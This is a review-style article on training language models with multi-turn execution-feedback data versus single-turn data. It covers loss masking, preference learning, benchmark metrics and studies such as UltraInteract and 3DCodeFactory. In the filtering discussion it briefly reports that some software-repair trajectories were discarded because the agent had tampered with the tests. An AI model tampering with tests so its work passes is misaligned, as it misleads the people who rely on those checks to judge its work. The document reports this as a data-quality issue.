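# Does training on multi-turn data with execution feedback improve reasoning in language models more than single-turn data?

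## What multi-turn training data with execution feedback is, and how improvement is measured

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, selecting each using probabilities for what could come next. Its developers first train it to predict a large body of text. They then train it further on a smaller set of examples meant to teach it to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems and write programs that run. These examples come in two main formats. Single-turn data pair one prompt with one finished answer. Multi-turn data contain several turns, each made up of one output of the model and a message from outside it, such as a test result or a user's reply. Execution feedback is a message that comes from running the model's code. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including the prompt, every output and every message.

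A coding assistant that runs commands and reads the results produces trajectories in ordinary use, so there is an obvious case for training on them. Whether this improves a model's reasoning depends first on how improvement is measured. First-answer accuracy is the share of problems a model solves with its first answer, before any feedback. Multi-turn accuracy is the share it solves within a set number of turns, with feedback between them. Either can change without the other, and mistaking one for the other causes much confusion in this literature.

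### One problem in two formats

Take a small task: write a Python function that returns the average of a list of numbers, and 0 for an empty list. The single-turn example consists of that sentence and a correct answer:

```python
def mean(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs) if xs else 0
```

The two-turn trajectory starts from the same sentence, but its first function forgets the empty list:

```python
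def mean(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

A test calls the function on an empty list, and Python stops with `ZeroDivisionError: division by zero`. The trajectory includes that message, followed by the repaired function, which is identical to the single-turn answer. The trajectory therefore adds a mistake, the error it caused, and the step from that error to the repair.

Training need not treat all of this text alike. A loss mask fixes which tokens the model must learn to produce and which serve only as context. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the loss in a standard form:

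$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $m_t$ is 1 or 0. A token with $m_t = 0$ adds nothing to the loss, but the model still uses it to predict later tokens. The common rule is to train on the tokens the model wrote and mask those its environment produced. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, sets out this rule segment by segment. Two variants depart from it in opposite directions.

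| Part of the record | Single-turn pair | Trajectory, common rule | Trajectory, mistakes masked | Trajectory, feedback included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty function | absent | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Error message | absent | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Repaired function | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the common rule, the model learns to write both the faulty function and the repair. *Structured Reasoning* avoids this by masking wrong first answers. *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly masks steps that caused tool errors in long software-repair trajectories, but it does not mask test runs that failed. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from GitHub projects, this raised the share of resolved issues from 40.2 to 42.2 per cent for a model with 8 billion parameters (8B) and from 50.4 to 52.6 per cent for a 32B model.

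Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, instead trained on the terminal output too, which made up about 45 per cent of their tokens. This made little difference at first. After both groups of models went through the same further stage of reinforcement learning, the 4B model trained on terminal output solved 7.2 per cent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 in one attempt, against 5.6 per cent for the 4B model trained without it. The 8B model trained on terminal output solved slightly fewer tasks than its counterpart in one attempt (11.0 against 12.3 per cent), but more when allowed sixteen (27.0 against 23.6 per cent). Two studies can therefore use identical trajectories but train their models on different parts of them.

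### Three ways of training on such records

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises the loss above on answers that already exist. These may come from people, a stronger model or the model itself. When the model produces its own answers, researchers usually generate many attempts, keep the ones whose final code passes the tests, and train on those. This procedure, called rejection sampling, is simple and takes little compute, but it makes no use of the failed attempts. In the formulation used in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a wrong answer contributes zero to the update.

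Preference learning trains on bad answers as well as good ones. DPO, the best-known such algorithm, takes a good and a bad answer to the same prompt and widens the gap between their probabilities, measured relative to a frozen copy of the model. Because DPO optimizes only this gap, the good answer's probability can fall as long as the bad one's falls faster. NCA also optimizes each answer's probability individually, which counteracts this fall. KTO uses single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs. With trajectories, the two answers in a pair can be continuations of the same history, such as a repair that works and one that doesn't.

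In reinforcement learning (RL) the model generates fresh attempts during training (on-policy data) and a reward scores them, for instance 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then makes the tokens of better-than-expected attempts more likely and those of worse ones less likely. PPO gets its expectation from a second network that learns to predict the reward. GRPO generates a group of $N$ attempts at the same prompt and uses their average:

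$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j$$

(The usual version also divides by the spread of the rewards.) If every attempt in the group fails, or every one succeeds, all the $A_i$ are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. When each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of this is $p^N + (1-p)^N$, which is about two thirds for a hard problem with $p = 0.05$ and eight attempts. Feedback between attempts can help here because it lets the model occasionally solve some problems it would otherwise almost never solve.

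### Two objectives

Song and colleagues write down the two things a developer might want. Let $\pi$ be the model, $x_0$ a prompt drawn from a collection $\mu$, and $R(x_0, y)$ the reward for answer $y$. The first objective is the expected reward of the first answer:

$$J_{\text{single}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim \mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_0)}\left[R(x_0, y)\right]$$

The second is the expected reward summed over an interaction of $H$ turns:

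$$J_{\text{multi}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} R(x_0, y_h)\right], \qquad y_h \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_h)$$

The prompt grows with each turn, so $x_1$ contains the original task, the first answer and the feedback on it. If the reward is 1 or 0 and the interaction stops at the first correct answer, the sum equals 1 exactly when the model solves the problem within $H$ turns, so $J_{\text{multi}}$ equals multi-turn accuracy.

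Suppose a model solves 30 per cent of problems on its first attempt and repairs a fifth of its failures in a second turn. Its two-turn accuracy is 30 + 14 = 44 per cent. If training raises the repair rate to a half without improving first attempts, two-turn accuracy rises to 65 per cent. If training instead raises first-attempt accuracy to 40 per cent and leaves the repair rate unchanged, two-turn accuracy rises to 52 per cent. It is therefore impossible to tell from multi-turn accuracy alone which skill improved.

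The separation is possible because the two answers respond to different prompts. Training can change the probabilities the model assigns after reading an error message without much changing those it assigns when it sees only the task. Both come from the same weights, so first answers may improve too, but $J_{\text{multi}}$ doesn't guarantee it. Song and colleagues point out that this objective would remain well defined even if the feedback were gibberish. When they ran ordinary multi-turn RL, second answers improved but first answers barely did. The incentive for a good first answer is even weaker when only the last answer earns the reward, since an early failure then doesn't reduce the reward if the repair works. In one such experiment, in *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the smaller model got better over three turns but worse at answering without feedback.

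### Counting successes at an equal budget

Most papers report some form of pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independently generated answers passes all tests. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate of a single try. To estimate the general case, researchers generate $N$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

averaged over problems. Success by turn $k$ looks similar and measures something else, the share of problems solved within $k$ outputs when each output after the first can draw on feedback. The names do not always help. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, reports "cumulative pass@1" after four rounds of repair, which allows up to five outputs per problem.

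Pass@k is misleading when each answer comes at the end of a multi-turn trajectory, because it counts a three-turn trajectory as one answer even though the model produced three outputs. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (Zheng, Decugis and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses n@k, the chance that at least one of up to $n$ submissions is correct when the model produces $k$ programs in total, counting every turn. Public tests supply the feedback and are used to select the submissions, while private tests, which the model never sees, determine whether a submission is correct. A 1@3 score can describe either one trajectory of up to three turns or three independent programs from which the public tests select one, so the two approaches can be compared under the same limit on model outputs.

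Zheng and colleagues ran it on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The scores are percentages of the 165 test problems:

| Model | One attempt | Up to three turns with feedback | Three independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.0 | 23.1 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.2 | 29.5 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 27.8 | 35.4 | 32.9 |

GPT-4o solved about 28 problems with one attempt, 38 with feedback over three turns, and 46 with three independent attempts. For this model with this prompt, discarding the failed program and starting again would therefore have worked better than using feedback. A paper that reported only the first two figures would show a sizeable gain from feedback and miss this. Feedback did better than independent attempts for the two Llama models, and for GPT-4o (31.5) once the prompts also asked it to reason before coding.

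If GPT-4o had the same 17 per cent chance of solving every problem, three independent attempts would include a correct program about 43 per cent of the time. The actual figure is far lower because problems differ in difficulty, the attempts resemble each other (the researchers set the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to a low 0.2), and the public tests sometimes select the wrong program. Repair is also limited, because each new program starts from a failed one. Zheng and colleagues found that when Llama 3.1 70B could generate 100 programs and submit 10, it did best with trajectories of at most three turns, although its pass@10 kept rising as they allowed more turns.

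Other studies from the period had already suggested that repairing programs has little advantage over generating new ones. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, gave Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a fixed number of programs to divide between new attempts and repairs. On APPS, a collection of Python challenges, GPT-4 with ten first attempts and one repair of each reached 1.05 times the success rate of 20 independent attempts. With two first attempts and ten repairs of each, it reached 0.97 times the success rate of 22 independent attempts. Diagnosis was the bottleneck. When human programmers explained the bugs in GPT-4's place, the share of successful repairs rose from 33.3 to 52.6 per cent. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, compared three complex debugging systems with a baseline that called the model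 again, at a gradually higher temperature, until a program passed the example tests. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the best of the three was not significantly more accurate than the baseline, and one of them cost over fifty times as much as the baseline.

These results come from models of 2023 and 2024, and newer models use error messages better. Arimbur repeated the comparison on HumanEval with five outputs per problem. Llama 3.1 8B still did better with independent attempts (79.9 against 76.8 per cent), Qwen3 32B tied, and Llama 3.3 70B did better with repair (93.3 against 90.9 per cent) while using less than half the tokens. The repairs ran at temperature 0 and the independent attempts at 0.8, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of feedback, and the gap at 70B is four problems. On long software tasks, Tao and colleagues found that adding turns was a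 better use of time than running parallel attempts until somewhere between 100 and 140 turns, after which parallel attempts were better.

A study of training data has to take its baseline of independent attempts from the trained model, because training may make each program more likely to be correct. That alone would raise the success rate by turn three, even if the model ignored every error message.

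### MINT and the effect of instruction tuning

*MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for multi-turn interaction, gave an early sign that post-training could improve a model's first answers but make it worse at using feedback. Its 586 tasks come from eight existing datasets and cover reasoning (mathematics and multi-step factual questions), programming, and decisions in a simulated household. In each turn, the model may run Python code and read the result, or propose a solution. It has at most five turns and two proposals, and after a wrong proposal it learns only that the answer is wrong. In a second setting, GPT-4 plays a helpful user and comments on the model's work. One-turn scores are very low partly because the researchers removed tasks that GPT-3.5 could finish within two turns.

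All 20 models gained from tools, by about 1 to 8 percentage points per extra turn, and GPT-4's comments added 2 to 17 points for most of them. A strong start did not predict a strong finish. Claude 2 solved 26.4 per cent of tasks in one turn and 39.9 within five, while the lighter Claude Instant went from 12.1 to 45.9. More relevant here is what happened to open models after instruction tuning, which is SFT on instructions and answers, or after RL from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers people prefer:

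| Base model and tuned version | One turn, before → after tuning (%) | Five turns, before → after tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 34B, instruction-tuned | 0.2 → 2.6 | 28.2 → 17.1 |
| Llama 2 70B, RLHF | 1.9 → 4.3 | 26.4 → 17.9 |
| CodeLlama 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.3 → 0.3 | 4.3 → 8.7 |
| Lemur 70B, instruction-tuned | 1.0 → 3.8 | 26.3 → 37.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned as Vicuna | 0.2 → 0.0 | 9.7 → 12.6 |
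| Llama 2 13B, tuned as Vicuna | 0.2 → 0.0 | 14.5 → 8.4 |

In the first two rows, the one-turn score rises but the five-turn score drops, by 11.1 points for CodeLlama 34B and 8.5 for Llama 2 70B. Wang and colleagues suggest that Lemur and the smaller Vicuna avoided this drop because their tuning data included ShareGPT, a collection of multi-turn conversations between people and ChatGPT. This is plausible, but the larger Vicuna was trained on the same kind of conversations and got worse. Formatting errors also make the results harder to interpret. About 15 per cent of the ShareGPT examples had a stray backslash before underscores, and the Vicuna models reproduced it in their code, which then failed to run. The tuned CodeLlama 34B wrapped its programs in the wrong tag on every programming task. The tag error cannot fully explain its decline, because its success rate also fell from 63.4 to 37.3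 per cent in the simulated household, where the error did not occur.

### What else differs between two training sets

MINT compared models that were already trained, and their training sets differed in far more than the number of turns. The same problem affects comparisons of open models generally. *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models have mostly picked up their multi-turn ability implicitly, from large instruction sets that mix single-turn and multi-turn data. Even when researchers deliberately build a multi-turn set, at least five other things tend to change along with the number of turns.

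Multi-turn training data usually differs from single-turn data in its tasks as well as its format. *OpenCodeInterpreter* (2024) trained on a 2:1 mixture of single-turn data from an existing collection and its own multi-turn dataset, Code-Feedback. If such a mixture produces better results than the single-turn collection alone, the improvement may come from the new problems rather than the multi-turn format. Isolating the effect of format requires using the same problems in both formats.

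Multi-turn examples also tend to be longer. The trajectories of Zhang, Makhija and colleagues average about 14,000 tokens each, far more than a finished answer to a short programming problem. A multi-turn dataset that covers the same problems as a single-turn one therefore contains much more text, and cutting it to the same number of tokens leaves fewer problems. Because a comparison can't match both the problems and the amount of text, careful researchers report which one they matched or try each in turn.

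Which model wrote the answers also matters. Tao and colleagues took their trajectories from Qwen3-Coder-480B, a model many times larger than the ones they trained. A small model may improve by imitating a large one, whatever the format of the data. Zheng and colleagues instead trained Llama 3.1 70B on trajectories it had generated itself, so their comparison does not involve a stronger teacher.

Filtering can change results by about as much as the loss mask does. Tao and colleagues trained an 8B model on 14,600 trajectories that had passed all tests, and it resolved 40.4 per cent of issues. Dropping about 500 low-quality trajectories, such as those that had tampered with the tests, raised this to 41.0 per cent. Adding 4,000 failed attempts that had at least found the right file raised it to 42.2 per cent. Execution feedback makes this kind of selection easy, so multi-turn sets often contain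 better-checked answers than the single-turn sets they are compared with.

The last difference is the training algorithm. Trajectories with many failed and repaired attempts provide pairs for preference learning and rewards for RL, so researchers who collect them want to use them for both. The comparison is then between a model trained by SFT on single answers and one trained by preference learning on trajectories. This happened with UltraInteract, a dataset built for both SFT and preference learning.

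## The UltraInteract study, where the data and the algorithm changed together

Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, built UltraInteract to train a family of models called Eurus. Each model first went through SFT on single answers and then preference learning on multi-turn pairs. The second stage raised nearly all the multi-turn scores, and the researchers attributed this partly to the data. The 2024 results don't show how much the data contributed, because the algorithm changed at the same time. In the conference version of the paper, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025) added a comparison that separates the two effects for one model. In that comparison, most of the gain in multi-turn mathematics came from preference learning on single-turn pairs.

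### Trajectories that grow from mistakes

UltraInteract covers about 86,000 problems in mathematics, programming and logic from twelve existing datasets. The researchers looked for problems that GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to solve. For each one, a model (usually GPT-3.5 Turbo itself) breaks the problem into steps and writes a solution in text or Python. A Python interpreter runs any code and returns the output or error message, along with whether the answer is correct. GPT-4 then writes a critique that locates the error and suggests a repair. GPT-4 is given the reference answer, which makes its advice more reliable.

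At each turn the researchers collected one correct and one incorrect action. The correct action ended its branch, and the next pair continued from the incorrect action and the feedback on it, for up to five turns. Every turn after the first thus followed a mistake. When a problem was too hard for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers tried stronger models, up to GPT-4 Turbo, and as a last resort gave the model the reference solution. The incorrect actions came from four open models, including Mistral 7B.

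In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the task is to simplify (−3 − 2i) − (1 + 4i). The first attempt stops with a syntax error. The second runs but returns −2 + 2i, and GPT-4's critique then gives the correct real and imaginary parts, −4 and −6. The preferred next action computes those numbers, while the rejected one makes another sign error. A model could learn this preference by copying the answer from the critique. UltraInteract's feedback is therefore much richer than plain execution feedback, and also richer than what a model receives in the basic setting of MINT, the test the researchers used for multi-turn ability.

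Much of the dataset is also single-turn. About 104,000 of its 220,000 pairs come from problems with no interaction, where each pair is a good and a bad answer to one prompt. Such pairs make up 81 per cent of the programming pairs.

### What each stage used, and what it changed

Yuan and colleagues used 287,000 correct actions for SFT. They found that the models did better without the interaction history, so each example consists of a problem and a correct final action. They also added general instruction data, including 30,000 ShareGPT conversations. The SFT models had therefore seen some multi-turn data, but none from UltraInteract.

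The researchers then applied three preference-learning algorithms, DPO, KTO and NCA, separately to the same SFT model at each size. They used all 220,000 UltraInteract pairs, now with their history, plus 340,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. In the table, all results are percentages. The single-turn columns show averages over three programming tests and five mathematics tests, and the MINT columns show the share of problems solved within five turns.

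| Model | Single-turn code | Single-turn maths | MINT code | MINT maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B, SFT | 44.9 | 54.2 | 15.4 | 28.4 |
| then DPO | 37.0 | 52.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| then KTO | 44.5 | 55.6 | 19.1 | 43.6 |
| then NCA | 43.4 | 56.0 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Eurus 70B, SFT | 61.0 | 60.3 | 31.6 | 40.4 |
| then KTO | 57.0 | 62.7 | 39.0 | 49.8 |
| then NCA | 61.5 | 63.4 | 38.2 | 39.6 |

Nine of the ten MINT scores rose. First answers changed much less. KTO and NCA raised their mathematics scores by between 1.4 and 3.1 points, and single-turn programming got worse in four of the five runs. The second stage mostly improved what the models did over several turns.

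These MINT scores are based on few problems. Wang and colleagues kept 136 programming problems and 225 mathematics problems from the three sources that the Eurus evaluation used for mathematics. At 7B, the programming gains from KTO, NCA and DPO are only five to eight problems each. The mathematics gains are more reliable than the programming gains for KTO, at 34 problems, and NCA, at 23, but DPO gains only nine.

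Familiarity with the test format may explain some of this. One of the paper's sample trajectories marks code and solutions with the tags that MINT requires, although another does not. MINT had already shown how much a wrong tag can lower a model's score. The researchers didn't report how often each Eurus model produced badly formatted output, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### The attribution claim and its missing cells

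Yuan and colleagues used only single-turn data from UltraInteract for SFT and used its multi-turn data for preference learning. They argued that UltraInteract, as well as the algorithms, therefore deserved credit for the improved interaction. The table shows the evidence they had in 2024, arranged by data format and algorithm. Scores are for the 7B model on MINT, with code first and mathematics second.

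| UltraInteract data | SFT | Preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 15.4 / 28.4 | No result |
| Multi-turn | In words only: worse than single-turn | DPO 20.6 / 32.4; KTO 19.1 / 43.6; NCA 21.3 / 38.7 |

Let $S_1$ be the score after SFT on single-turn data, and $P_1$ and $P_m$ the scores after preference learning on single-turn and multi-turn data. The observed gain then has two parts:

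$$P_m - S_1 = (P_m - P_1) + (P_1 - S_1)$$

The first bracket is the effect of the format under preference learning. The second is the effect of adding a preference stage, which includes extra training, incorrect answers and UltraFeedback pairs. Without a value for $P_1$, KTO's 15.2-point gain in mathematics could come entirely from either effect.

One could also split the gain using the other empty cell, SFT on multi-turn data. The researchers said only that discarding the history worked better, and gave neither scores nor the name of the test. If that also holds on MINT, multi-turn data made the models worse under SFT, and any benefit depended on combining it with preference learning.

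An ablation of the SFT data in the same paper does not test the effect of multi-turn data, because every training mixture used UltraInteract in its single-turn form or not at all. Yuan and colleagues trained the 7B model on four mixtures: the full one, one that replaced UltraInteract's actions with the original datasets' reference solutions, one without UltraInteract, and one with UltraInteract alone. The full mixture averaged 53.6 per cent over ten tests, none of which involves several turns, and the mixture with reference solutions averaged 44.0. They attribute the difference to the style of UltraInteract's answers, which split problems into steps and use code. The ablation is good evidence that these answers are useful.

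The DPO results at 7B do favour the data as the explanation. DPO lowered eight of the ten single-turn scores, including a fall from 20.0 to 8.3 per cent on LeetCode problems, yet it raised both MINT scores. If DPO had made the model generally better or worse, both kinds of score should have risen or fallen together. It seems more likely that the pairs taught the model something specific to interaction, even though training made its first answers worse. However, the MINT improvement is only sixteen problems out of 361, and the pairs also differed from the SFT data in ways unrelated to turns.

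The algorithm matters too. With the same pairs and starting model, the three algorithms' mathematics scores on MINT range from 32.4 to 43.6 per cent at 7B. At 70B, KTO finished ten points ahead of NCA. But no algorithm is consistently best. In Yuan and colleagues' later, larger model, built on Mixtral 8x22B, NCA led in mathematics (63.0 against 57.5) and KTO in programming (38.2 against 33.1).

### Why DPO behaved differently

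DPO gives each answer an implicit reward, which measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy of the model and $\beta$ is a constant, 0.1 for Eurus. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

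where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Both rewards start at zero. If the chosen answer's reward falls to −1 and the rejected answer's to −4, the loss still drops from 0.69 to 0.05.

Something like this happened in the 7B model. The average reward of chosen answers ended at −1.26 under DPO, against 0.40 under KTO and 0.16 under NCA. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward of −1.26 makes an answer about 300,000 times less likely than before. In a 400-token answer, each token becomes about 3 per cent less likely on average. At 70B the rewards under DPO fell without limit and the run failed, so the first table has no row for DPO at that size.

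Yuan and colleagues suggest that lowering the probability of a chosen answer matters more in reasoning than in conversation. A chat question has many acceptable replies, so a model can become less likely to give one of them and still answer well. Correct solutions to a mathematics problem are a tiny part of everything the model might write, so probability taken away from one of them will probably go to something wrong. As support, they note that the three algorithms rank in the same order by final reward of chosen answers as by average benchmark score, though this is a correlation across three runs.

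Work on mathematics with a Python interpreter suggests that DPO's trouble had as much to do with how the Eurus researchers used it as with the algorithm itself. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) point out that the gradient for each answer contains a factor of one over its probability. As the rejected answer becomes very unlikely, its term comes to dominate, and the model then mainly unlearns bad answers. They saw reasoning collapse within a few steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. With $2\times10^{-7}$ or $4\times10^{-7}$, and with answers generated by the model in training or a recent version of it, DPO improved all four models they tried. Eurus was trained at $5\times10^{-7}$ on answers written by other models, which are less probable under Eurus from the start.

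Raising the probability of chosen answers did not always help either. When Xiong and colleagues added a loss term to do this, accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 51.2 to 49.5 per cent. The same term raised accuracy from 27.9 to 30.1 per cent for a model that had received only 100 steps of SFT. The reward of chosen answers may therefore be a useful warning sign in some settings without causing good reasoning.

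### The missing cell, filled in 2025

To test the effect of the multi-turn format, Yuan and colleagues split the trees into separate single-turn pairs and ran the three algorithms on Llama 3 8B with both formats. The columns are the same as in the first table of results.

| Llama 3 8B | Single-turn code | Single-turn maths | MINT code | MINT maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 42.1 | 54.0 | 18.4 | 24.5 |
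| DPO, single-turn pairs | 36.9 | 53.3 | 22.0 | 37.0 |
| DPO, multi-turn pairs | 35.2 | 43.0 | 21.3 | 39.2 |
| KTO, single-turn pairs | 42.4 | 54.5 | 22.8 | 33.0 |
| KTO, multi-turn pairs | 41.8 | 56.1 | 26.5 | 37.4 |
| NCA, single-turn pairs | 41.9 | 55.6 | 17.7 | 35.5 |
| NCA, multi-turn pairs | 42.2 | 56.6 | 21.3 | 36.3 |

The results don't support the paper's description of the benefit of multi-turn trees for interaction as "huge". In mathematics, single-turn pairs alone produced 85 per cent of the gain over SFT with DPO, 66 per cent with KTO and 93 per cent with NCA. Restoring the history added 2.2, 4.4 and 0.8 points respectively. In programming, it added about 3.7 points, or five problems, with both KTO and NCA, and nothing with DPO. A modest benefit from the multi-turn format is plausible, since five of the six comparisons favour it, but a single run of each kind isn't enough to establish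 its size.

A model can thus improve at multi-turn tasks without training on multi-turn data. This model had already been trained on correct answers from UltraInteract during SFT, and the single-turn preference stage added the contrast between correct and incorrect answers. The improvement is therefore hard to attribute to the data or the algorithm alone.

UltraFeedback, the general preference data, contributed little. When Yuan and colleagues ran KTO on it alone, the average of the two MINT scores rose only from 21.5 to 24.0 per cent. The average reached 34.5 per cent with UltraInteract alone and 31.9 per cent with both datasets. So the contents of UltraInteract matter a good deal, even if its multiple turns account for a smaller part of the result.

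The effect of the format on first answers depended on the algorithm. Multi-turn pairs slightly raised single-turn mathematics scores with KTO and NCA but lowered them by ten points with DPO, mostly on two sets of simple word problems. The same DPO model had the best MINT mathematics score of the seven models, even though the reward of its chosen answers ended at −2.7, far below the rewards with KTO and NCA. Judging by this model, falling rewards indicate worse first answers but do not reliably predict multi-turn accuracy.

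This experiment may understate the value of multi-turn data, because the model had trained on execution feedback before the comparison began. The SFT mixture for Llama 3 included CodeAct, a dataset of interactions with a Python interpreter. The remaining combination of data and algorithm, SFT on UltraInteract's multi-turn data, still has no published score.

### Two later comparisons

Xiong and colleagues also compare what they call single-turn and multi-turn preference learning, but their comparison tests a change in the loss, not in the number of turns. Both versions train on full trajectories, in which the model may call a Python interpreter over as many as six rounds. The "single-turn" version treats the whole trajectory as one answer and includes the interpreter's messages in the loss, while the multi-turn version masks them. The multi-turn version scored 0.4 to 2.4 points higher on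 MATH in all eight comparisons, across four models and two algorithms.

Their baselines are more useful here because they compare SFT and preference learning on multi-turn data. SFT on the models' own correct trajectories reached 43.7 to 52.6 per cent on MATH, depending on the model. DPO with masking, which also used the incorrect trajectories, scored 1.7 to 3.9 points higher. Preference learning therefore has an advantage over SFT when both use multi-turn data.

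A more recent ablation found a much larger effect of format. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) compares training on multi-turn interactions with simulated users to a variant that kept the user models and execution checks but presented each task in a single turn. The variant averaged 28.2, against 34.0 for the full method. About four fifths of the loss came from a multi-turn version of LiveCodeBench-Pro, a competitive programming test, where the score fell from 43.2 to 29.2. The simulated users clarify their requests and change their requirements along the way, and a model trained on single prompts gets no practice at combining such messages. UltraInteract's turns, by contrast, mostly repeat one fixed problem with hints about the last error. The effect of format may therefore depend on how much new information each turn brings.

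## Experiments that keep the tasks and change the format of the data

Few researchers have trained the same model on one set of tasks written both as single answers and as trajectories. Five experiments come reasonably close, in 3D modelling, code translation, short programming problems, ordinary conversation and tool calling. Training on trajectories produced a large gain in 3D modelling and a loss in tool calling, with smaller and mixed effects in the other three. None of the five changed only the format, so how to interpret their results depends heavily on what else differed.

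### The final program or the whole trajectory

In *3DCodeFactory*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code that builds 3D scenes in Blender, an open-source 3D program, or Three.js, a library for 3D graphics in web browsers. Each task consists of a reference picture and a written specification. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempted each task up to six times, writing code, running it, looking at rendered images and revising. GPT-5.6-Terra scored the results, and the researchers collected two attempts per task that passed its checks and kept the better one, which left 5,045 trajectories.

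To compare formats, they made a second version of the same trajectories that kept only the task and the final code. They trained Qwen3.8-27B by SFT for one pass over each version, with the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size. The table also includes a model trained on randomly chosen, unfiltered trajectories for the same tasks. All scores are out of 100.

| Training data | Requirements met | Visual quality | Overall score |
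|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.70 | 48.34 | 53.02 |
| Final code only | 62.46 | 54.30 | 58.38 |
| Full trajectories, unfiltered | 74.27 | 53.45 | 63.86 |
| Full trajectories, filtered | 78.43 | 61.83 | 70.13 |

Training Qwen3.8-27B on final code alone raised its overall score on *BlenderWorld* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) by 5.36 points, while training it on full trajectories raised the score by 17.11 points. In each task, an agent receives one of 223 production briefs and can use many turns to inspect the scene, run Python, render images and revise its work. Half the score is the weighted share of yes-or-no requirements that the result meets, and half is a model's rating of the result's visual quality. Before this training, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 90 turns per task.

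The experiment therefore measures only multi-turn performance. Training on final code gave the model no examples of inspecting a render or editing an existing file, and such steps make up most of the test. BlenderWorld doesn't show whether training on trajectories also improves the first program a model writes.

Some of the gain comes from persistence. After training on trajectories, the model's median number of turns rose from 85 to 160, and its median output rose from 127,800 to 374,100 tokens. Before this training, it often stopped before it had finished the scene. Afterward, it looked at its renders about three times as often and started doing so earlier. Extra turns don't guarantee a better result. In Fang and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 79.9 with an average of 46 turns, while Seed2.1pro took 196 turns and scored 51.3. But learning to continue helps a lot when a model tends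 to quit early. This fits the scores, which improved more for requirements met (20.7 points) than for visual quality (13.5).

The amount of training also differed greatly. The average trajectory contains 1.09 million tokens. Wang and colleagues don't report the average for the final-code version, but another dataset of Blender programs in their comparison has roughly 13 tokens per line. At that rate, even 4,270 lines, the median amount of code in a whole trajectory, would be only about 56,000 tokens. The loss mask excludes tool output, which makes up much of a trajectory, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still writes a median of 468,000 tokens per task on BlenderWorld. The trajectory model therefore probably trained on at least eight times as many tokens as the final-code model.

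The trajectory model also received more updates. The researchers split long trajectories into pieces, and one pass over these took 765 updates of 48 pieces each. One pass over 5,045 short examples takes about 105 updates. The trajectory model's score climbed steadily throughout training, so stopping after 105 updates would presumably have produced a gain much smaller than 17 points. Whether that gain would still have exceeded 5.36 points is unknown.

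Quantity alone was not enough. The model trained on unfiltered trajectories scored 6.27 points below the one trained on filtered trajectories, and did no better in visual quality than the model trained on final code. It also took more turns (a median of 178), repeated its edits more often and made more faulty tool calls. The model seems to have learned to finish its scenes from long examples, but to have needed good examples to learn to build them well.

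The size of the filtering effect is less certain because GPT-5.6-Terra both selected the training trajectories and judges the test under BlenderWorld's official protocol. Filtering may partly have selected for that model's biases. In a blind check, three specialists in 3D modelling agreed with the model's choice between two attempts in 77.3 per cent of cases. The comparison between formats avoids this problem because the filtered trajectories and the final-code examples end in the same programs.

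The baseline scores are another reason to be cautious about small differences. Fang and colleagues measured 47.7 for the untrained Qwen3.8-27B, while Wang and colleagues report 53.02. That gap is as large as the 5-point gain from final code, so the gain could depend on details of the test set-up, but the 17-point improvement is too large to be explained that way.

### First attempts and repairs in code translation

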